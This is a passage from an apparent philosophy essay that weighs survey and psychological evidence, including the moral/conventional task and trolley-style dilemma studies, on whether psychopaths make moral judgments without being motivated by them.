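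The evidence comes from four online experiments. Half the participants had to say whether a character "believes" he ought to do something, and half whether "at least on some level" he "thinks" he ought to. One character, adapted from an example of Stocker's, is a politician who worked for the poor for years and now cares only about his family and friends. In the first group, 60% said he believes he ought to help the poor, and in the second, 78% said he thinks so on some level. In a version where he cared only about getting rich and wouldn't help even if it took almost no sacrifice, the figures were 46% and 69%.

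The effect was largest in the case of Michael, an honest worker in a sandwich shop who becomes resentful and starts lying about his overtime. 17% of participants said he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said he thinks so on some level. Some might have supposed that Michael now had moral grounds for lying, since his employer had treated him badly. With an extra sentence ruling this out, the figures were 16% and 55%.

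As a useful safeguard, the experimenters also asked participants whether the character had any motivation left, and excluded the few who thought he did. But the two belief questions differ in more than one way. When Björnsson and colleagues asked about the psychopathic Anna, "believes" and "herself thinks" drew almost the same answers, so the words "at least on some level" may be responsible for much of the effect. "Herself thinks" did get far fewer people to say yes about the woman who follows other people's usage, but nothing in these stories suggests that the characters do that. "At least on some level" makes it easy to say yes about someone who is torn, or who was honest for years and hasn't quite given up his old opinion. It doesn't make people say yes about everyone, though, since only 6% said that a politician who had always served the rich thinks on some level that he ought to help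 the poor.

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* also attributes the high figures in Strandberg and Björklund to their use of "thinks" rather than "believes". This is doubtful, because they presented their stories in Swedish, and Swedes were very reluctant to attribute a moral judgment to Anna when Björnsson and colleagues asked what she herself thinks. A better suggestion is that stories about charity are biased against internalism. Someone who has given a great deal may have done enough, so readers can agree that people ought to help the poor without expecting him to feel motivated to give more. Honesty is different, because having told the truth in the past doesn't entitle anyone to lie. The suggestion about charity fits the retired idealist better than Anna at the phone counter, whose gift would cost her nothing.

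Even if "belief" has two senses, the dispute may not be only about words. A thin belief that lying is wrong would have moral content but need not move anyone, which is what externalists say is possible. Thick beliefs do motivate, but only because we have counted action or feeling as part of them, so their connection with motivation is not a surprising fact about morality. People are also more reluctant to say "believes" when the belief is about grammar. When a disillusioned copy editor stopped correcting comma splices, 65% said she believes she ought to correct them, while 87% said she thinks so on some level. This reluctance is therefore weak evidence that moral judgment has a special connection with motivation.

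### Slips and rational agents

An internalist may object to the whole method because people who understand a concept can still misapply it. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* describes an experiment about a student called Karen, whose physics teacher says that the earth goes round the sun. Karen holds that it does not, but she writes the expected answer in the exam anyway. Nearly half the participants said that Karen knows the earth goes round the sun but does not believe it. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it, so they could treat these answers as a mistake. They could also conclude, as the paper does, that people were using "believe" in a more demanding sense, and the percentages alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

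Some of the answers about Anna must be mistakes. Even when she struggled with herself and felt guilty afterwards, a fifth of the participants denied that she believed she was doing wrong, which hardly any internalist would say. But Björnsson and colleagues found that people were generally confident in their answers, and an error rate of about a fifth can't explain why around half said yes about the psychopath. An internalist who dismisses all those answers needs to say what the mistake was. One reasonable suggestion is that participants confused Anna's own opinion with other people's, but the "herself thinks" question shows that this explains only some of the answers.

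Smith's version of internalism is harder to test, because it concerns people who are practically rational. Björnsson and colleagues report Richard Joyce's objection that Nichols never told his students that John was rational in this sense. Describing Anna as mentally healthy doesn't solve the problem, because Smith would call her indifference irrational however healthy she was. Researchers could ask people whether she is irrational, but in everyday speech the word suggests confusion or self-defeating behaviour, and a calm egoist shows neither. They would have to teach participants Smith's meaning first, and then the survey would no longer collect the untutored answers that made it worthwhile.

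Other internalists don't claim that the link with motivation is part of anyone's concept of moral judgment. Björnsson and colleagues mention the possibility that moral judgments are states whose psychological function is to motivate, and that we have to discover this about them. Similarly, people had to discover what water is made of, and couldn't have done so by asking how the word is used. For an internalist of this kind, what anyone says about Anna matters little compared with how actual psychopaths think about right and wrong.

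## Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

Psychologists have mostly approached this question with the moral/conventional task, a test designed for children. It tests whether a person treats moral wrongs as more serious, more general and less dependent on authority than breaches of convention. If psychopaths fail it, internalists have a reason besides psychopaths' lack of moral motivation to doubt that they make moral judgments.

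The task goes back to the psychologist Elliot Turiel. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris describes Turiel's conversation with a five-year-old boy. The boy thought it would be wrong to hit other children even at a school that allowed it, because hitting hurts them. But he thought children could go naked on warm days if the school had no rule against it. According to the psychologist James Blair, healthy children make this distinction from the age of 39 months.

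Blair used eight short stories set in a school. In the moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child leaves the classroom without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam (2010) used the same stories and described the procedure in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. The experimenter reads a story aloud and asks whether the act is OK, how bad it is on a scale from 1 to 10, and why it is bad. The experimenter then takes away the rule by asking whether the act would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. Other versions of the task also ask about generality, for instance whether the act would be wrong in another place.

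These are the answers we would expect from someone who draws the distinction as Turiel describes it:

| Question | One child hits another | Two children talk in class |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility: is it OK? | No | No |
| Seriousness: how bad is it? | Very bad | Not so bad |
| Justification: why is it bad? | It hurts the other child. | It is against the rules. |
| Authority: would it be OK if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
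| Generality: would it be wrong at a school with different rules? | Yes | No |

Nichols (2002) notes in *Norms with feeling* that a large tradition of research studies the capacity for moral judgment through the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. The distinction is useful for this because the authority question, like the tests for the inverted-commas use, shows whether a speaker's answer changes when the rule does. Someone who says that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it does not seem to be reporting the teacher's rule.

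A psychopath who says that hitting a child would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it could still be reporting a convention, one wider than the school's rules. Most people think that a teacher's permission can't make it right to hit a child, and he could have learned this about them without having any moral opinions of his own. So a correct answer to the authority question is some evidence that he has made a moral judgment, but not proof.

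### Blair's psychopaths

In a 1995 study of 20 incarcerated adults, Blair compared psychopaths with other inmates. The psychopaths did not distinguish stories about moral wrongs from stories about breaches of convention the way the other inmates did, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Sackris found more than 1,800 works citing the study on Google Scholar, and he thinks much of the belief among philosophers that psychopaths are morally impaired rests on it.

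As Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's psychopaths tended to say that neither hitting nor talking in class would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is surprising, because we might expect people with no moral understanding to say that both are fine if the teacher allows them. Summaries of the study often leave out the direction of the mistake and say only that psychopaths "fail to draw the distinction".

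Dolan and Fullam's scoring can hide which mistake a person makes. They give 1 point for each "no" and 0 for each "yes", so scores on the moral and conventional stories each range from 0 to 4. When the teacher permits everything, someone who draws the distinction perfectly scores 4 on the moral stories and 0 on the conventional ones, a difference of 4. Someone who thinks all rules depend on the teacher scores 0 on both, and someone who thinks no teacher could permit any of these acts scores 4 on both. The difference is zero in either case, although the mistakes are opposite. Blair's psychopaths were closer to the person who scores 4 on both.

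This is awkward for an internalist who says that psychopaths use moral words in inverted commas. If they were reporting the school's rules, they should have changed their answers when the teacher changed the rules. They were right to insist that hitting would still be wrong, and their only mistake was to say the same about talking in class.

Blair's other samples were also small, with 40 adults in one study and 32 children in another, published in 1997. Dolan and Fullam report that the children with psychopathic traits in the 1997 study gave much the same answers as the other children while the ordinary rules were in force. Once the teacher had given permission for the acts, they distinguished less sharply between the moral and the conventional stories. They mentioned victims about as often as the other children did, but in a larger sample in 2001, Blair and two colleagues found that children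 with psychopathic traits mentioned victims less often after the rule was lifted.

Dolan and Fullam then tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18, all with conduct disorder and living in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. They used scores on a youth version of the PCL-R to divide the boys into a high group of 45, a middle group of 31 and a low group of 39. Under the ordinary rules, all three groups distinguished moral from conventional stories equally well. When the teacher gave permission, the high group distinguished them less well than the middle group. Dolan and Fullam do not report a difference between the high and low groups, although we would expect that contrast to be the clearest if the ability to draw the distinction declined steadily as psychopathy increased.

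The boys with high scores also tended to find both kinds of act more permissible than boys with low scores did, and they thought the conventional breaches less serious. Blair's adults, by contrast, had been strict. Dolan and Fullam kept all the answers from custodial staff, so a boy who believed his answers were confidential had little to gain by sounding reformed. The boys' leniency might also be due to their age, but it makes it harder to believe that psychopaths are naturally strict about every rule.

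### Distress and good impressions

Blair had predicted that psychopaths would fail the task. In many social species, an animal stops attacking when its opponent shows submission, and he proposed that humans have a similar mechanism, which another person's distress sets off. A child hits a playmate, sees him cry and finds the sight unpleasant. Eventually she dislikes the thought of hitting anyone, and thinks it wrong whether or not a teacher forbids it. Nobody cries when she talks in class, so she learns only that the teacher forbids it. A psychopath who lacks this response to distress would have no such reason to treat hitting differently from talking.

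According to Sackris, researchers were already giving up this mechanism by the mid-2000s. But in Blair's later model, which concerns the brain systems that process emotion, the problem also comes from a weak response to other people's distress. Both theories can explain why psychopaths say little about victims and treat moral and conventional breaches alike, but not why psychopaths are so strict about both. Someone who sees no difference between hitting and talking in class should think that a teacher can permit hitting, since a teacher can permit talking.

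Blair therefore added that his participants wanted to make a good impression. They were locked up, and might have hoped that seeming to respect every rule would get them released earlier.

An obvious difficulty is that the other inmates had the same incentive, since they were locked up too, but did not make the same mistake. Blair can answer that both groups wanted to make a good impression, but the other inmates knew better how to do it. On this account, someone who understands why hitting is wrong can see that he doesn't have to condemn children for talking when their teacher has said they may. A psychopath who lacks this understanding can't tell which rules he needs to defend, so he defends them all.

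But the psychopaths may have tried harder to impress Blair. A manipulative man might know perfectly well that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, and still say otherwise because he thinks it will help him. His answers would then be evidence of dishonesty, not of a missing concept. We can't tell from Blair's results alone whether the psychopaths misunderstood the distinction or lied about it.

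### Blind, or only less able?

Jesse Prinz thinks that moral judgments are rooted in emotion, and he argues for this partly by claiming that psychopaths can't make them. If people who lack the emotions also lack the judgments, the emotions may be part of what it is to make a moral judgment. In earlier work, Levy himself used Blair's results to argue that psychopaths can't recognize moral demands as such. On this reading, a psychopath sees no more reason to avoid hurting someone than to avoid parking on a double yellow line, because the only objection he knows of to either is that it's against the rules.

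The children with psychopathic traits did distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but more weakly than other children, so "diminished" describes the studies' results better than "blind". It is also closer to Kumar's view that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent.

If psychopaths are blind to morality, they make no moral judgments and can't be counterexamples to internalism. But if their capacity for moral judgment is only diminished, they presumably make some, and the internalist would have to show that each one comes with some motivation to act on it. The moral/conventional task can't show this, because participants don't have to act on their judgments about the hitting or the talking.

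According to Levy, Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols suggest instead that the strict answers might show that psychopaths regard all norms as moral rather than conventional. A psychopath would then make more moral judgments than the rest of us, and his indifference to them would support externalism. This reading has the advantage of taking the answers at face value. But psychopaths often explain a wrong by citing the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they think talking in class is wrong in itself. If talking is wrong because the teacher forbids it, it should stop being wrong when she allows it.

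Vargas and Nichols have another objection that doesn't depend on how we interpret the strict answers. Even if psychopaths can't see why a victim's suffering matters, they might learn about morality in some other way, since not every moral rule is about suffering. Some people think an act is wrong because God forbids it, or because a virtuous person wouldn't do it. A believer who condemned murder only because it breaks God's law would do badly on the test if the experimenter wanted answers about the victim, but it would be odd to say that he makes no moral judgments.

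Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, asks whether the psychopaths in Blair's study were giving their own judgments. He calls a judgment deferential if the speaker is mimicking normal people's moral opinions, or trying to describe or follow them. A nondeferential judgment rests on the speaker's own view of what counts as a reason. Finlay thinks psychopaths' judgments must be deferential. They call nearly the same things wrong as other people do, and they often appeal to the rules. But he says their behaviour obviously shows that they give no weight to the rules or to other people's welfare when they decide what to do.

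An internalist can't use this argument without begging the question, because it assumes that a person's own moral judgments have to affect his decisions, which externalists deny.

Finlay also argues from psychopaths' mistakes that many of them don't properly understand what ordinary people feel. A psychopath who understood other people's feelings without sharing them should do almost as well as they do if he tries to answer as they would. Finlay accepts, for the sake of argument, that psychopaths do worse, and adds that they also perform poorly on some tests of recognising emotions. Poor understanding would explain how a person could defer to others and still get the answers wrong. However, the inference fails if psychopaths gave strict answers to look law-abiding, because someone who gives a wrong answer on purpose may understand the question very well.

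### Removing the reason to be strict

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders would no longer benefit from being strict. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to say which ones. An offender who condemned everything would have known that half of his answers were mistaken. The researchers also tested healthy people outside prison for comparison.

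Offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the list. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their sample was more than five times as large as the one in Blair's 1995 study, and their result suggests that participants in that study gave strict answers more to make an impression than because they lacked a concept.

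Although the overall psychopathy score did not predict accuracy, two of its facets, the affective and the antisocial, did. Levy reports that offenders with more of the affective traits, such as shallow feeling and lack of guilt or empathy, did worse. These traits matter most to the dispute over internalism.

Kumar objects that the 2012 task was easier than Blair's, and Levy similarly complains that the hint about half the items gave psychopaths a kind of scaffolding. Suppose an offender thinks that every act on the list would be wrong whatever the rules said, but that hitting is worse than talking in class. In Blair's version, he would give the same answer about both. In the 2012 version, he could put the worst half of the list in one pile and the rest in the other, and might get every item right without thinking that a teacher's permission makes a difference to any of them.

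The result still has some value. To rank the acts correctly, the offender has to see that hitting is worse than talking, which is one of the things the original task was meant to test. But he can do this without seeing that a teacher can make it right to talk but not to hit.

Levy's main objection is that the change altered the question. Blair had asked people whether an act would be wrong without a rule, but Levy says that Aharoni and his colleagues asked whether normal people would think so. An anthropologist could answer this about a society whose morality she rejects, as long as she knew how its members use moral words. Levy finds it unsurprising that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, since intelligent people are good at picking up patterns in how others talk. He suggests that when this method fails, people have to rely on their own judgment, and those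 with weak emotions do worse.

Levy argues that someone who has only learned how people talk can answer even the authority question. Most words apply because of the facts, not because an authority says so. A government can't make a poisonous mushroom safe by announcing that it is. Similarly, if people call an act "wrong" because it hurts someone, the word still applies when a teacher permits the act. Anyone who has noticed when people use the word can work this out, even if he doesn't think hurting people is wrong.

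Levy concludes that the psychopath may well be the amoralist of the older philosophical debate, who knows what the moral rules are but doesn't accept them. He would then lack moral knowledge, because nobody can know that an act is wrong without believing it. Levy says that this argument, unlike the traditional one, does not assume internalism. It relies on the prediction that psychopaths, if asked the right questions and given no reason to make a good impression, will deny that some moral prescriptions are binding on them.

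Levy is right that a prediction of this kind could support his view without begging the question, but the questions put to psychopaths would need careful wording. If we asked Brink's amoralist whether moral rules are binding on him, he might say no and mean only that he doesn't intend to keep them, while still thinking it wrong to break them. A psychopath's denial would support Levy only if it meant that the act isn't wrong, and not just that he has no reason to avoid it.

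Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2014), in *What's wrong?*, returned to moral understanding in psychopathic offenders. The traditional task doesn't separate whether a person endorses a moral claim from whether he knows that his society accepts it. This hardly matters for most people, who endorse most of what their society teaches about hitting and stealing. It matters a great deal for psychopaths, because an internalist can attribute a pass to the psychopath's knowledge of other people, and an externalist can attribute a failure to his trying to impress the experimenter.

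### Whipping, then and now

All of this takes for granted that healthy people draw the distinction. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) question that in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Earlier researchers had claimed that people everywhere judge harmful acts to be serious, wrong in general and wrong whatever an authority says. But Kelly and his colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence concerned the kinds of harm young children do to each other in the schoolyard.

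They asked about harms from the adult world instead. In one example, reported by Sackris, a captain whips a man who has neglected his duty. Only about 10% of people said this would be permissible in 2004, but more than 50% said it would have been permissible 300 years ago, although the whipping would hurt just as much in either case. So either whipping is not a moral matter, which is hard to believe, or people don't treat all moral wrongs as wrong at all times and places.

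A defender of the distinction can reply that participants were applying one moral principle to different circumstances. They might have thought that a captain may use force only when he has no gentler way to keep his crew safe, and that captains had fewer alternatives 300 years ago. Or they might have meant that a captain who knew no better was not to blame. On either explanation, the wrongness of whipping doesn't depend on what people accept. But the reply works only if participants had such reasons in mind, and we can't tell whether they did from their answers about whether the whipping was permissible.

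The psychologists Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the 2007 argument on several grounds, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly responded in *On the Morality of Harm*. Sackris adds that a 2015 follow-up by Quintelier and Fessler again found that people's judgments of wrongness varied with what they believed the local conventions were. Kumar thinks that the features of moral judgment usually occur together but don't have to, so he replies that a few examples in which they don't are not enough to refute the theory. He is right if the exceptions are rare. To find out, researchers would need a much wider range of examples than children's quarrels and a captain's use of a whip.

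Everyday examples also cause problems for the distinction. Levy observes that pinching someone hurts but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can permit each other to punch, though punching people is usually a moral matter. Jumping a queue breaks a convention, but it also wrongs the people who kept to it and expected others to do the same. Researchers who use the task ask about seriousness, authority and harm as if the answers would always support the same classification, but they often don't.

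The wording of the question also seems to matter. Sackris describes a study by Margoni and Surian (2021) in which people judged moral wrongs set in distant times or places. They readily condemned the acts when giving their personal judgment, but treated them more like breaches of convention when explicitly asked to evaluate them in the foreign setting. Quintelier and Fessler suggest that people may also call an act wrong everywhere only because they expect every society to have a rule against it. Such people would give the "moral" answer to the question about generality while thinking about conventions.

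Sackris goes further and denies that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment. He argues that if people made a deep distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, we would expect the two kinds of judgment to involve different brain activity, but the evidence suggests that both come from general processes of judgment. The only brain-imaging study of the task that he knows of found that both use largely the same areas. This shows at most that the brain has no part dedicated to moral judgment that psychopaths could lack. The distinction could still be real, since people can tell loans from gifts even if they use the same parts of the brain to think about both.

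The whipping results also don't explain away Blair's findings, because he gave psychopaths and other inmates the same schoolyard stories, the kind that produces the expected pattern most reliably, and the two groups answered differently. But the whipping results do undermine the inference that someone who gives an unusual answer makes no moral judgments. More than half of the people in the 2007 study thought it was acceptable for a captain to whip a man 300 years ago, and nobody concludes that they make no moral judgments.

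## Do psychopaths know right from wrong and not care?

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopaths respond to moral dilemmas much as other people do, and concluded that psychopaths understand morality but are indifferent to it. If they are right, psychopaths may be the amoralists that externalists need, since someone who knows that an act is wrong presumably judges that it is. But this counts against internalism only if "don't care" means that psychopaths have no moral motivation at all.

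### Fourteen psychopaths and a trolley

Cima and her colleagues used 21 dilemmas from earlier research. Seven involve impersonal harm. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch that diverts it towards one person. The other 14 involve personal harm. In one of these, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, although either act kills one person and saves five. A common explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death is more upsetting. If so, people with weak emotions should be more willing than others to push him.

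The participants were 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and 35 healthy men. They answered yes or no when asked whether they would cause the harm described in each dilemma. All three groups said yes less often when the harm was personal, and the groups did not differ significantly for either personal or impersonal harm. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make normal judgments about these dilemmas without normal emotions.

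The study included so few psychopaths that it could easily have missed a real difference. A comparison of 14 men with 35 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming one person to benefit others. The psychopaths said yes more often than the other groups in eight of these, and by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of the eight.

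It is also unclear how psychopathic the 14 men were. The cutoff was a PCL-R score of 26, and their reported average was 27.08, with a standard deviation of 8.61. But the maximum score is 40, so if nobody scored below 26, the standard deviation could be at most about 4 with that average. Either some of the men scored below the cutoff or the published figures contain a mistake.

The wording of the question causes a more serious problem. "Would you push him?" is about what a person would choose, which may differ from what he thinks is right. The psychopaths said they would refuse to inflict personal harm about as often as healthy men did. If we take them at their word, this suggests that they are about as unwilling to do it, which counts against the claim that they don't care. If they instead took the question to be about right and wrong, their answers are evidence of what they think, but not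 of how they would act. Either way, the answers support at most one half of the title.

"Know right from wrong" is an odd description of the result. Philosophers disagree about whether you should push the man, so the answers can't be marked right or wrong. The study found that psychopaths answer as other people do, which someone could manage by working out what other people would say. To check for lying, Cima and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The groups again gave similar answers, but a man who wants to seem decent can easily say that promises are very important.

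### Larger samples

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used dilemmas like the trolley problem. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people give their reasons for a moral decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People score higher if they appeal to general principles such as human rights, and lower if they appeal to self-interest.

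In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits gave more of the answers that the researchers counted as abnormal.

| Studies | Correlation with psychopathy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | Yes |
| Dilemmas | 0.16 | Yes |
| Moral reasoning | 0.10 | No |
| Published | 0.18 | Yes |
| Unpublished | 0.03 | No |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. Differences in psychopathy explain about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The paper's abstract also describes the correlation for moral reasoning as significant, but the results section gives a p-value of 0.11, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The gap between published and unpublished studies also narrowly missed significance, but it suggests that even 0.14 may be too high.

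The correlation may exaggerate any moral deficit for another reason. Marshall and her colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the abnormal answer, but utilitarians, who clearly have moral opinions, think it is the right one. Similarly, someone who defends stealing the drug on the grounds that he would be lonely without his wife gets a low score for moral reasoning, but he may sincerely think that the theft would be right.

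The total of 4,376 participants also makes the evidence about psychopaths look stronger than it is. Most of the participants were students or members of the public who rated their own personalities. Only six samples, with 238 people in all, used the PCL-R, and many of them scored too low to count as psychopaths. Correlations in these six samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.59.

In 2020, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research, concentrating on clinically diagnosed psychopaths. According to Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, they concluded that psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgment as the people in comparison groups. Sackris also quotes Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong, who in 2013 found no evidence that psychopaths have severe deficits in moral cognition. Their more cautious conclusion is better, because most of the studies were too small to rule out a moderate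 impairment, though they would probably have revealed a complete inability to tell right from wrong.

### Three reasons to say yes

Luke and colleagues did find a difference in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people. They used the CNI model, which deals with an ambiguity in the standard dilemmas. If a woman would push the man off the footbridge, she may care a great deal about the consequences, give little weight to the norm against killing, or simply prefer acting to doing nothing, and we can't tell which from her answer to a single dilemma.

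The CNI model separates these explanations by comparing answers to four versions of the same dilemma. In one example, a doctor could develop a treatment for other people by giving a patient a dangerous drug without his consent.

| Situation | What would have better consequences? | What does the norm require? |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment would end a deadly epidemic. | Giving the drug | Not giving it |
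| The treatment would end an outbreak of colds. | Not giving the drug | Not giving it |
| A colleague is about to give the drug to end a deadly epidemic. | Letting him | Stopping him |
| A colleague is about to give the drug to end an outbreak of colds. | Stopping him | Stopping him |

A doctor who cares only about consequences would give the drug to end the epidemic but not to end the colds, and would stop her colleague only if he was trying to end the colds. A doctor who cares only about the norm would never give the drug and would always stop her colleague. A doctor who prefers inaction would neither give the drug nor stop anyone.

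The model estimates three probabilities from the pattern of answers. C is the probability that the consequences determine the answer. N is the probability that the norm determines it if the consequences don't. I is the probability that the person chooses inaction if neither does. The probability of giving the drug to end the epidemic is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), and the probability of giving it to end the colds is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The difference is C. So if 50% of people would give the drug to end the epidemic and 20% would give it to end the colds, C is 0.3.

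We can find N by comparing two cases in which the consequences count against acting but only one of the acts breaks the norm. Suppose that 55% of people would stop a colleague who was about to end the epidemic, while 20% would give the drug to end the colds. In the model, this difference of 0.35 equals (1 − C)N. Since C is 0.3, N is 0.5.

Luke and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and that the interpersonal and affective traits accounted for this. They found no reliable link with sensitivity to consequences or with a preference for inaction. So when people with these traits choose to sacrifice one person to save several, it is probably not because they care more than others about saving lives.

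However, a person may have a low N because he does not think it very wrong to give the drug without consent, or because he thinks it very wrong but is not much troubled by that. Only the second explanation could be a problem for internalism.

### How wrong is it?

Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, argues that most studies have looked for the wrong kind of difference. Participants in these studies say whether an act is right or wrong, or whether they would do it. But if psychopaths have weak emotions rather than none, they could agree with everyone else that theft is wrong and still think it less seriously wrong. Cima and her colleagues took their result as evidence against the importance of emotion, but on this view it is what we should expect if moral judgments come from emotion.

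Marshall and colleagues report some evidence of a difference like this. In a separate analysis of questionnaires about moral concerns, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone. The correlation was −0.26, stronger than the correlation for the dilemmas. These people also gave less weight to fairness, purity and authority, though those correlations were weaker.

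Larsen's suggestion would help internalists. If a psychopath thinks theft is only slightly wrong and has only a slight motive not to steal, his motivation is in proportion to his judgment. An externalist who noticed only that he calls theft "wrong" would overestimate the gap between his judgment and his motivation.

The suggestion is hard to test, as Larsen admits. If every wrong seems less serious to psychopaths, they may still rank murder above theft and theft above lying, as other people do. When a psychopath calls something "very wrong", he may not mean as much by it as other people do. Larsen proposes asking people which wrongs the law should forbid, assuming that people want laws only against acts that seem bad enough to them. But a psychopath might oppose a law against fraud because he commits fraud, or support one because he owns a business.

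### Judging one way and choosing another

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked participants whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is asleep. Participants with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would divert the fumes, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The difference came from the emotional and interpersonal traits. Each extra ten points on that part of the psychopathy questionnaire raised the odds that a participant would say they would do it by about half.

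This is weak evidence for the gap between judgment and motivation that externalists describe. The study examined ordinary personality differences among 102 French students, 91 of them women, rather than diagnosed psychopathy. Tassy and colleagues also analysed the two questions separately, and found a significant effect on choice but no significant effect on judgment. This doesn't establish that the two effects differ, since the effect on choice only just reached significance.

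Even a clear difference would not refute internalism. Suppose a student thinks it would be wrong to divert the fumes but says he would do it. He may be reluctant to kill the sleeping patient but care more about saving 53 lives. In that case he has a moral motive, but another motive outweighs it. A student who thinks it acceptable to divert the fumes but wouldn't do it isn't acting against his judgment, because an act can be acceptable without being required.

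In half of the dilemmas, the person who would die was a relative of the student, such as a cousin. Students were much less willing to sacrifice a relative than a stranger, and Tassy and colleagues found no sign that psychopathic traits weakened this reluctance. The reluctance might reflect affection rather than moral motivation, but it suggests that students who scored high on psychopathic traits were not indifferent to everyone.

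Tassy and colleagues thought the distinction between judgment and choice could explain why earlier studies disagreed. They suggested that Cima and her colleagues found no difference because they had asked about judgment ("Is it moral for you to"), while studies of choice did find one. But the paper by Cima and her colleagues gives the question as "Would you X?", so they found no difference in a study of choice. Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010), in *Moral identity in psychopathy*, did find a difference with a question about judgment. They asked 214 online volunteers whether it would be "morally appropriate" to sacrifice one person for several, and those with more psychopathic traits said yes more often. The distinction between judgment and choice therefore doesn't explain the pattern of results, though it matters a great deal to internalism.

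### Less motivation, or none?

Glenn and colleagues were mainly interested in moral identity, which is how important having moral traits is to a person's sense of who she is. Participants read a list of traits, such as being caring, fair and hard-working, and rated statements like "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am". People with more psychopathic traits agreed less. On a second questionnaire, traits such as honesty and generosity mattered less to them than to other people, but traits such as being funny or logical mattered about as much.

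The researchers then checked whether psychopathic traits were linked to weak moral identity only because people with those traits had different moral opinions. Apparently they were not, since the link was almost as strong after taking answers to the dilemmas into account. The researchers suggest that psychopaths may behave badly because they lack an important motive for behaving well.

However, their figures show a weaker moral identity, not a missing one. On the questions about how people privately see themselves, the average score was 5.92 out of 7. Given the strength of the association, we would expect someone whose psychopathy score was two standard deviations above average to score about 4.6, which is still above the scale's midpoint of 4. The participants were website visitors who rated themselves, so diagnosed psychopaths might score much lower. They might also score higher if they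 lied.

Moral identity also differs somewhat from the motivation that internalism requires. A nurse may stay late with a frightened patient because she thinks she ought to, without considering whether she is a caring person or wanting to be one. A man may care a lot about being thought generous but feel no inclination to give when nobody is watching. The questionnaires are therefore only indirect evidence of whether particular moral judgments motivate people.

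Physical measurements are harder to fake. Sackris describes a 1997 study in which Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic men and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. The psychopaths reacted less than other men to crying faces, but not to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth. This suggests that they have less sympathy than most people. But an internalist doesn't have to say that moral motivation consists of sympathy. A man unmoved by tears might still be somewhat reluctant to steal because he thinks stealing is wrong. The psychopaths' reaction to the faces was also only weaker than other men's, not absent.

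Psychopaths' reputation for having no remorse doesn't settle whether they know right from wrong and don't care. Clinicians rate remorse when they diagnose psychopathy, so reporting that psychopaths show little of it partly repeats how clinicians identified them. Showing little remorse also leaves open whether any psychopath has none at all.

Larsen and Sackris doubt that psychopaths lack emotion altogether. They point to people whose brain injuries nearly abolished their emotions, and who became almost inert. Sackris describes one such patient who did not speak while she was ill, and later explained that she had had nothing to say because nothing mattered. Psychopaths, by contrast, pursue money, sex and excitement with some energy. Sackris argues that if weak emotions prevented psychopaths from acting on their moral judgments, they would also have trouble acting on their other judgments,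 even about what to eat.

This is a good objection to the idea that psychopaths have little emotion of any kind, but it is less convincing against the idea that they lack one particular source of motivation. The psychopaths in Blair's study reacted normally to a picture of a shark but weakly to one of a crying face, so someone could presumably be afraid for himself and feel very little for others. Sackris replies that people may not have separate moral emotions that could fail by themselves. But a man could be indifferent to other people without any such failure, if his ordinary emotions responded to his own prospects and not to theirs.

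These studies provide decent evidence that people with psychopathic traits have less moral motivation than others. But none was designed to find a person who judged an act wrong and had no motive at all to avoid it, and none did. In a better test, similar to the story about Anna and the two phones, researchers could offer psychopaths a choice between two equal payments, one of which also helps a stranger, and ask before they choose whether it would be wrong to refuse the help. If those who say yes still choose at random, this would be much stronger evidence of indifference than a criminal record, although a few choices could not rule out a very faint preference.

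### A mixed group

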